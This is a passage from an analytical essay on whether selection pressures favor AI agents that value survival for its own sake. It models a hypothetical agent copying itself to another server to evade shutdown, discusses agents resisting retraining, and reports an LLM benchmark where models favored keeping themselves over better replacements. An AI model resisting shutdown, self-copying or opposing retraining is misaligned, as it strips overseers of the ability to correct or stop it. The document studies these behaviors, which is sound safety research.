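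Piccinini and Schulz also make two arguments against egoism that don't depend on how much computing it requires. First, animals often lack the information to reach a reliable conclusion, and more computing would not supply it. Second, an egoist whose sense of well-being tracks only its own reproduction will fail to help relatives when doing so would harm it but spread their shared genes. Both arguments rely on differences in behavior, so they can't distinguish between agents that behave identically. Piccinini and Schulz say their evolutionary argument is not conclusive. For survival drives, it supports only the claim that skipping a derivation is an advantage when the derivation takes a lot of computing and its answer is nearly always the same.

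### Giving a limited agent a different reward

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can, makes the trade-off between values and computing more precise. Designers normally reward a program for exactly what they want it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), asked whether this is the best choice, and defined the optimal reward function as

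$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here h is everything that happens in the agent's lifetime when it pursues reward r, F measures how well that lifetime went by the designer's standard (or by evolution's), and the average covers all the environments the agent might meet. R is the set of rewards the designer can choose from. Since one of them equals F, the best reward in R can't do worse than F. Whether another reward does strictly better depends on the agent and the environment, and the evidence on this comes from experiments.

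Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how far ahead an agent could plan. Their agent was a simulated bird on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could see the worm, learned from experience where its moves led, and planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

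From some positions the bird had to look eight steps ahead to find any reward for eating. With a shorter horizon, every action there looked equally worthless, so it moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second reward of

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This is close to 1 for actions it hasn't tried for a long time, so it encourages systematic exploration. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best weights on the two rewards and then measured performance over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

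At depth 0 the bird didn't plan at all, and the extra reward made no difference. At depths 8 and 9 the bird already acted optimally with a reward for eating alone, so nothing could improve on it. In between, the extra reward helped greatly. At some depths the bird did as well as, or better than, a bird that looked two steps further ahead but had only the reward for eating. For a planner that examines every sequence of the bird's five actions separately, two more steps mean 25 times as much work. (A planner that reuses its intermediate results would save much less.)

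In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and its model of the world didn't record which corridors it had already checked. Sorg and colleagues report these results, converted here to worms per 1,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.0086 |
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Best mixture of the two rewards | 74.5 |
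| Agent that keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Singh and colleagues, who ran the same kind of experiment, explain that its model predicts food at places where it has eaten before, so the bird gets stuck. The best mixture of rewards put almost seven times as much weight on exploring as on eating, although the designer cared only about eating.

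The advantage shrinks as planning improves because the extra reward substitutes for foresight. A bird that can see the whole route to the worm needs no separate reward for moving toward it. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly concluded that valuing steps along the way helps only an agent that understands the world imperfectly.

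These experiments did not test a reward for survival, and the bird could not die. But suppose an agent plans ten steps ahead and its reward for the finished accounts comes at step 50. It would find no reason to survive, and a small reward for every step of existence would supply one. An instrumental agent could match this behavior by planning 50 steps ahead, which takes more computation. This gives the terminal agent a temporary advantage. If developers build agents that plan 50 steps ahead because the work requires it, the instrumental agent needs almost no extra computation to find a reason to survive.

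A built-in value can also be useful in more than one environment. In one experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird couldn't tell apart two locations inside a dark room. When it was rewarded only for eating, it ate 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. When they also penalized it for entering places where its model was unreliable, among other changes, it ate 89.5, close to the best possible figure of 90.3. It ate 89.6 in the dark room with a reward they had tuned for an environment with a giant fan instead. The right correction depended mostly on the weakness of the bird's model, which was the same in both environments. Similarly, a survival drive that compensates for short planning might work for accounts, customer service and programming, so a developer would have to find it only once.

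Finding a suitable reward function can take a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 of them for one experiment. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead improves the reward gradually, using the agent's own experience. Testing rewards in advance requires no computation from the finished agent. The gradual method adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, so finding a survival drive this way would require extra computation for as long as the adjusting continued.

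The extra reward need not be permanent. Singh and colleagues contrast their optimal rewards with "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing the best policy. Adding a shaping reward is equivalent to changing the learner's starting estimates of how good its options are, and experience eventually overwrites those estimates. A shaping reward for survival would therefore resemble a stored rule that the agent can revise, while a permanent reward for survival would be a terminal drive.

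The experiment with 54,000 reward functions shows that a permanent reward can help when its benefit comes late. An agent could open boxes, but in one condition they contained no food for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty for having a box half-open (−0.01) than for most other situations (−0.05). The agent therefore kept opening boxes and was ready when the food arrived. Singh and colleagues note that a shaping reward would have helped only if it had lasted until then.

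### When a learned response becomes built in

If learning a response takes a lot of time or computation, selection can favor variants that have it from the start. Hinton and Nowlan simulated this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), using a deliberately extreme example. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which can be set in about a million (2²⁰) ways. The network increases fitness only if all 20 are right, so 19 correct settings are no better than none.

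Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One makes the connection present, another makes it absent, and the third leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. The organism tries random switch settings and keeps the ones that produce the right network, if it finds them. Offspring inherit the genes but not the switch settings their parents found.

The simulated evolution never solved the problem without learning, but with learning it succeeded after far fewer than a million organisms. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right network on each trial, so having only half the genes correct can still help it. Selection then favors organisms with more correct genes, because they find the network sooner. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) explains that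 organisms first discover the complex trait by learning, and ordinary selection then makes it innate without transferring what they learned into their genes.

The selective pressure to fix switches genetically weakens as fewer are left to learn. With ten left, fixing one more gene correctly cuts the average number of trials from 1,024 to 512, but with two left, it cuts the average only from 4 to 2. Hinton and Nowlan found very little pressure to specify the last few connections genetically. The harder a response is to learn, the more selection favors building it in. Working out that unfinished accounts are a reason to keep running is more like setting the last switch than the first ten, so selection should do little to build in that response.

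They also say that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have trouble finding the solution. Avoiding shutdown probably isn't such a case, because even partial success improves survival. An agent that responds to one kind of shutdown message survives more often than one that responds to none.

Software weakens the pressure further. Hinton and Nowlan explain that an organism could pass on what it had learned only by working backward from its adapted brain to the genes that would produce it, which is generally very hard. An operator can pass on an agent's learned conclusion directly by copying its notes or updated weights, so the copies don't have to repeat the reasoning.

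Even if a response becomes built in, it need not be a terminal survival drive. The simulation fixes connections that produce a useful response, but nothing in it represents wanting. If an agent's weights came to produce shutdown avoidance without the agent working out afresh why to survive, the avoidance could be a reflex without desire, a stored rule that serves the task, or a terminal drive. It would be a terminal drive only if the agent planned for survival in unfamiliar situations, even when it saw no use for surviving. Conversely, Hinton and Nowlan mention the possibility that some features genes now specify were once goals that an organism's ancestors had to learn to achieve. Similarly, an agent that once wanted to survive could have descendants that simply copy themselves whenever a certain message arrives.

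### The cost in the illustrative population

Take the version of the illustrative population in which each round fills all the places from scratch, and let an agent's chance of being the source of each copy be proportional to the computing it has left. Every agent starts a round with 1,000 units. The instrumental agents spend 2 units, or 0.2%, on working out why survival matters, and the terminal agents spend nothing on this. Both survive threats equally often, so

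$$s = \frac{1000}{998} - 1 \approx 0.002$$

The ratio of terminal to instrumental agents grows by a factor of 1 + s per round on average. Going from 1% to 99% of the population means going from a ratio of 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 9,801. The number of rounds this takes is

$$t = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln(1 + s)} \approx \frac{9.19}{0.002} \approx 4{,}600$$

At one round a day, this would take more than 12 years. At one round an hour, it would take about six months. A saving of 2% would cut the number of rounds to about 455, and a saving of 0.02% would raise it to about 46,000. Developers who replace their agents with a new design every year would end a daily process long before a 0.2% saving had much effect, unless the new design inherited the same drives.

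The figure of 4,600 also depends on the population being large enough for chance to average out. In a population of 1,000, 1% is ten agents, and with s at 0.002 their descendants take over only about 4% of the time. In a population of a million, 1% is 10,000 agents, and their descendants almost always take over.

If working out why to survive uses 0.2% of an agent's computing, s is 0.002 here, because copying is proportional to the computing that remains. Open selection might work roughly like this if agents compete for computing time. Human-directed selection can respond more weakly or more strongly. If managers ignore differences below 5%, s is zero. Suppose instead that they compare agents in random pairs on one job each, keep the cheaper agent, and replace the other with a copy of it, and that bills vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 20%. A terminal agent then beats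 an instrumental one about 50.3% of the time, and in an evenly mixed population s is about 0.006, three times the value under proportional copying. The managers would be very unlikely to notice the difference, because they would need about 80,000 bills for each kind of agent before the gap between the averages reached two standard errors.

All of this assumes that the instrumental agent repeats its reasoning every round. Suppose instead that it writes "avoid shutdown" in its notes, that reading the note costs 0.02 units per round, and that it works out the conclusion again only every n rounds. Its average cost per round is

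$$\frac{2}{n} + 0.02$$

The table gives the consequences when copying is again proportional to the remaining computing. All its values are illustrative.

| How often the instrumental agent does the reasoning | Average cost per round (units) | s | Rounds from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round, without a note | 2 | 0.002 | about 4,600 |
| Every 10 rounds | 0.22 | 0.00022 | about 42,000 |
| Every 100 rounds | 0.04 | 0.00004 | about 230,000 |
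| Once, and every copy inherits the note | about 0.02 | 0.00002 | about 460,000 |

Checking the conclusion every 100 rounds reduces the computation by 98%. The remaining advantage of 0.00004 is far too small to outweigh chance among 1,000 agents, and would matter only in a population well above 25,000.

Keeping a rule in a note can also take a lot of computation, because a language model typically processes its instructions and notes at every step of a job, not only when a threat arrives. If the model reads a ten-token rule at each of 200 steps, it processes 2,000 tokens, twice the 1,000 tokens of reasoning the rule was supposed to save. Reading a token usually takes less computation than generating one, and operators can often reuse earlier processing, so the comparison is less lopsided than these counts suggest. The agent could also look up the rule only when a shutdown message arrives,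 or its developers could train the rule into its weights. A terminal drive that comes from a sentence in the agent's instructions takes as much computation to read as a rule of the same length. If both are in the notes, or both are in the weights, selection for lower computing use would barely favor either.

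## What happens when the agent's goal changes

Slow reasoning and extra computation can handicap an instrumental agent, but it still tries to stay running, as the terminal agent does. A *goal change*, in which an agent's main goal is replaced, can leave the two agents trying to do different things, which also makes it a natural experimental test. Goal changes happen when developers retrain the agent, when operators give it another job, or when it completes the job it had.

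If the accounts agent finishes its work before the shutdown message arrives, it will still copy itself to the second server if its survival drive is terminal, but will stay where it is if the drive is instrumental. More time or computation wouldn't change this, because the instrumental agent has already reasoned correctly.

The blend of Altman's two objectives, with weight α on existing, shows where the difference comes from:

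$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left((1-\alpha)\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right)\right]$$

A goal change replaces the task reward $r_t$ with another reward and leaves the "alive" term unchanged. For the instrumental agent, α is zero, so its whole objective changes. If the job is finished and the task reward is zero from then on, the instrumental agent is indifferent between all courses of action, but the terminal agent still gains α for each further step it exists.

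Whether a terminal survival drive outlasts the old goal depends on how the goal changes. If operators only write new instructions, a drive stored in the weights remains. Retraining alters the weights and might weaken or remove the drive. A drive that came from a sentence in the instructions disappears when someone deletes that sentence.

### When a new goal gives no reason to survive

Most new goals restore the reason to survive. If operators move the instrumental agent from accounts to payroll, it has to keep running to do the payroll, and it resists the next shutdown just as the terminal agent does. The two agents act differently only in particular cases:

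- *The task is finished.* This depends on how broad the goal is. "Reconcile tonight's accounts" comes to an end, but "keep this company's accounts reconciled" doesn't. Even with the narrow goal, an agent that is slightly unsure of its work might want to stay on and check it again.
- *A successor would do the task better.* An agent that cares only about the accounts should prefer that a more accurate agent do them.
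- *Stopping serves the goal.* An agent told to cut the company's computing bill might find that it is itself the largest item on the bill.

An instrumental agent may not only stop resisting shutdown but also shut itself down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown. So the agent with the computing bill would switch itself off without waiting for a threat. The theorem does not determine what an agent will do if it is indifferent between the two outcomes, as the instrumental agent may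 be when its task is finished. Its choice would then depend on small considerations, such as whether somebody else could use the server.

Thorstad also gives a reason why such cases could be more common than the usual argument for instrumental survival drives suggests. That argument shows that survival helps with many goals taken one at a time, but an agent may have several goals that conflict. If the instrumental agent wants both to finish the accounts and to respect the operator's wishes, it might accept a shutdown with the accounts half done.

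According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when researchers at Google DeepMind explained that a more capable system would replace them. An agent with an instrumental survival drive would do this, but so would a model that had no survival drive and had misunderstood the earlier instructions.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested the successor case on 23 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded). In each of 1,000 scenarios, it asked a model about the same software upgrade twice, once as the deployed system and once as the proposed replacement, which always had better average benchmark scores. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one but replacing it when it played the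 new one. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning.

An agent that cared only about the work would give the same answer in both roles, so the reversals look like a sign of terminal survival drives. But a model might just be arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns it. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the rate measures choices, not motives.

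One model, Qwen3-30B, was also told that the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the old system. Its rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9%, and its reasoning variant's rate fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, although the 33.2% figure varied a lot between runs. Either drive could produce this effect, since a terminal agent might count the fine-tuned version as itself, and an instrumental agent might expect that version to share its goals.

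A low rate is also ambiguous. When the researchers used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced even by models with lower reported scores. An instrumental agent that understood the scores should object to a worse successor, so the model's agreement looks more like general deference than concern for the work.

### How often such cases arise

Theoretical work on instrumental convergence gives one way to estimate how many goals favor shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares options by how many reward functions make each one optimal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an agent with randomly generated final goals would choose if every outcome were equally likely to be the one it wants. Suppose a running agent can bring about any of nine outcomes, and shutdown leads to a tenth. A random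 goal then ranks shutdown first with probability 1/10. That probability falls as more outcomes become available to a running agent, which is why *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes this work as implying that only "a very particular reward function" makes an agent shut down.

Gallow gets much higher figures in *Instrumental Divergence*. He also draws an agent's desires at random, but he first fixes a decision and then asks which act the desires would favor. In a one-off choice between two acts with different consequences, random desires are equally likely to favor either, so half of them would favor accepting the shutdown. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

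The two results are compatible. The figure of one in ten depends on the nine further choices that only a running agent can make. Gallow agrees that random desires favor acts that lead to more choices later, but he points out that this isn't the same as favoring survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play roulette.

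Random goals are a poor guide to an accounts agent, because developers choose its goals. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence might be of limited use for prediction, partly because we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals.

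A better method is for an operator to sample past shutdown threats and count how many came when the agent's goal gave it no reason to keep running, regardless of what the agent did. Suppose a sample of 400 threats includes 24 that arrived after the work was finished, 12 when a better successor was ready, and 4 when stopping would have served the goal. The goal gave the agent no reason to keep running in these 40 cases, or 10% of the sample. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 7% and 13%.

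The count covers only one deployment, and the next may have more or fewer of these situations. It also includes cases in which the agent doesn't know that its reason to run has gone, perhaps because it hasn't heard that a better successor is available. The operator can correct for this by multiplying each count by the share of cases in which the agent had the relevant information.

### The same difference under two selectors

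Suppose such cases make up 10% of rounds in the illustrative population. In the other 90%, both agents protect themselves, and each survives with probability 0.9. The ratio of their fitnesses is again the ratio of their survival chances.

Under open selection, a terminal agent protects itself in every round, so its chance of surviving stays at 0.90. An instrumental agent doesn't protect itself in the special cases, and it survives them with probability 0.5, the same as for threats that came too fast for it. Its overall chance is

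$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

and the selection coefficient is

$$s = \frac{0.90}{0.86} - 1 \approx +0.047$$

If a population starts with 500 terminal and 500 instrumental agents, an average of 450 terminal and 430 instrumental agents survive the first round. Terminal agents would make up 99% of the population after about 100 rounds.

Under human-directed selection, suppose the operators always copy an agent that accepts shutdown in one of these cases and remove 90% of those that resist. The chances of getting into the next round are then

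$$\text{instrumental: } 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.91$$

$$\text{terminal: } 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

so s is 0.82/0.91 − 1, or about −0.10. Instrumental agents would make up 99% of the population after about 44 rounds.

The agents and their behavior are the same in both calculations. The sign of s depends only on which agent does better in the special cases, and its size depends mostly on how common those cases are. The values below are illustrative.

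| Share of rounds in which the goal gives no reason to survive | s under open selection | s under human-directed selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | about +0.0045 | about −0.010 |
| 10% | about +0.047 | about −0.10 |
| 30% | about +0.15 | about −0.29 |

A real population might face both kinds of selection, with some of the special cases happening where nobody is choosing and the rest in front of an operator. The two effects cancel when about 69% of the special cases are unsupervised. Terminal agents gain above that share, and instrumental agents gain below it. Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about which kind of selection AI systems face, and for how long.

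The value of −0.10 assumes that terminal agents don't know, or don't trust, the operators' policy of always copying agents that accept shutdown. A terminal agent that knew and trusted the policy would accept shutdown too, and s would be zero. If half of the terminal agents did, s would be about −0.05. A developer who announced the policy to make agents cooperative would therefore also remove the means of selecting against terminal drives.

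The operators in this example tolerate resistance when there is still work to do. Suppose instead that they remove 90% of resisters in every round, and that neither kind of agent adapts. The instrumental agent's chance of surviving a round falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 and the terminal agent's to 0.10, so s is about −0.47. The stricter policy lowers both agents' chances in ordinary rounds, and almost all of the instrumental agent's advantage comes from the one round in ten in which it complies.

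A stored rule has a different effect here than it had on reliability and cost. After a goal change, a rule such as "avoid shutdown" makes the instrumental agent protect itself for no reason until it reconsiders. If it checks the rule in one round out of ten, independently of when its goal changes, it follows the outdated rule in 90% of the special cases. Under open selection, this cuts s from 0.047 to about 0.0045. Under human-directed selection, s goes from −0.10 to about −0.011, because the operators now remove most of the instrumental agents in these cases too.

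Selection could therefore change how often instrumental agents reconsider their rules. Where nobody supervises copying, agents that never reconsider would do best, and after enough goal changes they would be hard to distinguish from terminal agents. Operators who reward compliance would instead favor agents that reconsider often.

### Resisting the change itself

So far, neither agent has had any influence over the change to its goal. An agent that learns of a planned change might try to stop it. Bostrom argues that for an agent with instrumental motives, keeping its final goals is "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". For example, an agent that is retrained to do payroll will not finish the accounts, even though it is still running.

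Gallow finds support for this part of Bostrom's argument. In one of his examples, an agent can keep its desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. If each of the three possible outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three.

This can reverse the usual expectation about which agent is more cooperative. Suppose operators plan to retrain an agent before it finishes the accounts. If it resists, it has a 30% chance of escaping and finishing them, and otherwise the operators delete it. The instrumental agent resists, because a 30% chance of finished accounts is better than none. Now give the terminal agent a value of 1 for surviving, weighted by α, and a value of 1 for the finished accounts, weighted by 1 − α. Accepting is worth α and resisting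 is worth

$$0.3\alpha + 0.3(1 - \alpha) = 0.3$$

so it accepts if α is above 0.3, provided it counts the retrained version as itself. If this choice replaced the ordinary threat in 1% of rounds of the illustrative population, the terminal agent's chance of entering the next round would be 0.901 and the instrumental agent's 0.894. That makes s about +0.008, under human-directed selection. Operators who delete agents for resisting retraining would be selecting for agents that care more about surviving than about their work. (If the retraining also removed the terminal drive, the agents would survive but the drive wouldn't spread.)

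An agent that can edit its own goals might also drop a terminal survival drive. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to discard part of its goals if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. A terminal survival drive matters mostly when survival doesn't serve the agent's other goals. If such cases are rare enough, an agent that values those other goals highly might achieve them better without the drive. But it would judge the change by its present goals, which include survival, so it would have to expect that dropping the drive wouldn't endanger it much.

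### The cost of valuing survival for itself

A willingness to give up any job to survive can also make an agent worse at its job. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a general form of this problem, in which a reward function gives an agent credit for a step toward a goal as well as for the goal itself. They show that even a little credit for the step can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal.

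Their model has three states. In the "common" state the agent earns 0 per step. If it chooses to move, it reaches the means (which they call the instrumental goal) with probability ε per step. It can stay at the means indefinitely, earning −1 per step, or move on to the end (the terminal goal), where it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

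With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 every 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The *value* of a state, written $V_*$, measures what it leads to. It is the total future reward from that state under the best policy, counting only the excess over the long-run average. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a substitute reward function $\hat r$ *conflates* reward with value if, for some constants c > 0 and k,

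$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

where β is above 0 and at most 1. The constants only rescale and shift the rewards, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. The table gives the figures for this example with c = 1, k = 0 and the value of the common state set to zero.

| State | True reward r | Value $V_*$ | Substitute reward with β = 0.2 |
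|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The end still gives a far larger substitute reward than the means. But staying at the means gives about 2.6 on every step, while going round the whole cycle averages (0 + 2.6 + 19.8)/17, or about 1.3 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1. With β = 0.1, staying gives only about 0.8 per step and the cycle about 1.2, so the agent keeps moving and does exactly what the human wants. The agent's behavior switches at a β of about 0.126.

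The agent gets stuck at the means because reaching the end sends it back to the common state for a long time. If the substitute reward differed from the true one only at the means, the agent would stay there once the means gave more than 1.25 per step, even though the end gives 20. Marklund and colleagues use a reward of M/20 as an illustration, but that reward keeps the agent at the means only if ε is below 1/19. Here it would be 1, which is too small.

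Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximizes the substitute reward has a true average of −1. The proof gives sufficient conditions, which for a minimum degree of 0.1 are M above 900 and ε below 1/30.

The theorem covers only this three-state model, but Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the agent can't often visit the high-reward states but can often visit some state that has a high value and a reward well below average. They describe an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to climb a ladder and get a key to complete the level. A reward function learned from human feedback gave credit for being near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

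Sorg and colleagues also rewarded a means when they rewarded their simulated bird for exploring, and the bird ate more worms as a result. But its extra reward dropped to zero when it repeated an action in the same place, so it couldn't collect the reward by staying put. An agent rewarded for each step it exists can collect that reward forever by doing nothing except keeping itself safe.

Marklund and colleagues apply their result to shutdown. Suppose the human wants the agent to shut down, and the reward function gives some credit for steps toward shutting down. The agent may then stay on indefinitely, collecting that credit without ever taking the last step. They call this treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but by the definitions used here it would be an instrumental survival drive, since the agent keeps running only to collect the credit. The example still shows that an agent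 can resist shutdown even when its designers meant shutdown to be its goal.

The paper is about reward functions that don't match what a human wants, and it doesn't model selection. Applying it to survival drives is an inference that substitutes fitness for the true reward and staying safe for the means. The analogy is imperfect because an agent that only keeps itself safe still leaves one copy per round, itself.

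To see when selection would punish this, return to the original illustrative population, in which survivors keep their places and 100 places fall vacant each round. Add one terminal agent that spends all its time on its own safety and does no accounts. Its chance of surviving a round is 0.95 instead of 0.9. If the process fills vacant places with copies of randomly chosen survivors, the agent's fitness is

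$$0.95 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx 1.056$$

compared with 1 for the others, and selection favors it. If the process copies only agents that finished their accounts, this agent leaves nothing but itself. Its fitness is 0.95, and s is about −0.05.

That is a much milder penalty than in the three-state model, because average fitness in a population of constant size is 1, and an agent that merely survives comes close to that. The penalty grows when successful agents multiply quickly. If the population doubled every round through copies of agents that finished their work, the idle agent's fitness would still be 0.95 while the average was about 2, so s would be about −0.5. Staying safe would then meet the second of the two conditions, since it would be easy to keep doing and would yield far lower fitness than average.

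Most terminal agents would presumably do some work. Suppose the population stays constant and an agent's chance of filling a vacancy is proportional to the work it finishes. An agent that survives with probability 0.95 then keeps pace with the others if it does about 47% of the normal amount of work. So selection on finished work would remove agents that do almost no work, but it would favor an agent that gave up a tenth of its work for the same chance of survival.

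## Testing for a difference, and what experiments have shown so far

An instrumental agent can fall behind a terminal one because it reacts too slowly, because it spends computing on working out why to survive, or because a goal change leaves it with no reason to survive. An experiment on real agents might well measure all of this at once. If the differences act independently, their fitness ratios multiply. With the illustrative values used so far, open selection gives

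$$\frac{0.90}{0.88} \times \frac{1000}{998} \times \frac{0.90}{0.86} \approx 1.072$$

and human-directed selection gives

$$\frac{0.90}{0.88} \times \frac{1000}{998} \times \frac{0.82}{0.91} \approx 0.923$$

Under open selection, s is about +0.07, so terminal agents go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 130 rounds. Under human-directed selection, s is about −0.08, so they fall from 99% to 1% in about 115 rounds.

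The differences aren't quite independent, since an agent with no reason to survive loses nothing by being slow. Allowing for this lowers s under open selection only from +0.072 to +0.071. A stored rule has a much larger effect. If the instrumental agent's rule covers every fast threat and the agent reconsiders it once every ten rounds, s under open selection drops to about +0.0047, and going from 1% to 99% takes about 2,000 rounds. An experimenter therefore has to decide at the outset whether the agents may store rules.

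Smaller effects are harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose an experimenter starts with 500 agents of each kind, refills all 1,000 places every round, and counts the terminal agents after 20 rounds. Drift alone typically moves this count by about 70 in either direction. The table gives illustrative values for the expected count and for the number of separate populations needed to put the average count two standard errors from 500.

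| Source of the difference | s | Expected terminal agents after 20 rounds | Populations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three effects, open selection | +0.072 | about 800 | 1 |
| All three effects, human-directed selection | −0.077 | about 170 | 1 |
| All three effects, open selection, with a stored rule | +0.0047 | about 523 | about 36 |
| Computing cost alone | +0.002 | about 510 | about 200 |

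Longer runs help. After 200 rounds, about 22 populations would be enough to detect the computing cost.

### A selection experiment

To find out whether selection favors either drive, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Build agents with known drives. In a simple planning program, like the simulated bird of Sorg and colleagues, the experimenter writes the objective and can set the weight α on existing directly. Language models are harder, because training one on examples of an agent that values its existence might only teach it to talk like such an agent.
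2. Confirm that the agents match at baseline. Both kinds face the same shutdown threats, with long warnings, plenty of computing and unfinished work, and the experimenter compares their choices, speed and computing use. A few trials without a visible difference prove little. If both survive about 90% of threats, it takes about 7,200 threats for each kind to show that their survival rates are within one percentage point of each other, and a gap of one point would already make s about 0.01.
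3. Change one condition at a time. The experimenter might shorten the warnings and leave everything else alone, then restore them and make copying depend on unused computing, then let the agents finish their accounts before the threat arrives. Each change needs a run under open selection and another in which people, or rules that people have set, decide which agents to copy.
4. Run several populations in each condition, since a single population can drift a long way by itself.
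5. Include a control with equal fitness, in which "terminal" and "instrumental" are just labels on identical agents. If one label keeps spreading, something is wrong with the copying procedure.
6. Test the surviving agents' drives again at the end. If the experiment includes further training or mutation, an agent descended from a terminal one may no longer have a terminal drive.

Measuring survival directly can take less work than running a population. To detect the difference between survival rates of 0.90 and 0.88, an experimenter needs to test each kind of agent on about 2,000 threats, with fast and slow ones mixed in the usual proportions. Running the population as well can still reveal differences nobody thought to measure, such as one kind of agent making copies that fail more often.

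It also matters whether all agents face the same situation in the same round. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection among copies of a deployed agent, in which human rewards determine which copies continue and all copies face the same state at once. Having many copies then doesn't spread the risk, because if every copy takes the action that humans don't reward, none of them continues.

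In the illustrative population, an agent's goal gives it no reason to survive in 10% of rounds. If agents face these rounds at different times, human-directed selection gives an s of about −0.10 from this effect alone. If all the agents face them at the same time, each such round removes 90% of the terminal agents and none of the instrumental ones. One such round in every ten multiplies the ratio of terminal to instrumental agents by $0.1^{0.1} \approx 0.79$ per round on average, so s is effectively about −0.21. Under open selection, making the rounds simultaneous raises s from about +0.047 to about +0.061. Two laboratories with the same agents and threats could therefore get quite different results just by scheduling the threats differently.

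### Removing the value of the goal

The standard test of whether an animal's action depends on its goal is called *outcome devaluation*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the lever. They return the rat to the lever but give it no food, so that it can't learn anything new from the results of pressing. If the rat now presses less, its pressing depended on the value of the food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing has become a habit.

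For the accounts agent, the operator could cancel the accounts and then send the usual shutdown message. The agent's weights should stay fixed during the test, for the same reason the researchers withhold the food. The operator also has to remove every other instrumental reason for the agent to keep running. An agent that doubts the cancellation, or expects payroll work tomorrow, still has an instrumental reason to copy itself to the second server.

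An agent that copies itself anyway may have a terminal drive, or it may be following a stored rule that it hasn't reconsidered. To help separate these possibilities, the operator can also ask the agent to review its reasons before acting, or use an unfamiliar threat, such as a notice that the agent's access to the machine will expire.

| Agent | Usual message, accounts canceled | Same, after reviewing its reasons | Unfamiliar threat, accounts canceled |
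|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental, reasons afresh each time | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Instrumental, narrow stored rule | Copies itself | Accepts | Accepts |
| Reflex with no desire behind it | Copies itself | Copies itself | Does nothing |
| Terminal | Copies itself | Copies itself | Copies itself |
| Instrumental, broad rule it can't revise | Copies itself | Copies itself | Copies itself |

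The last two rows are the same, so neither these tests nor selection in only these situations can distinguish a terminal drive from a sufficiently broad and rigid rule.

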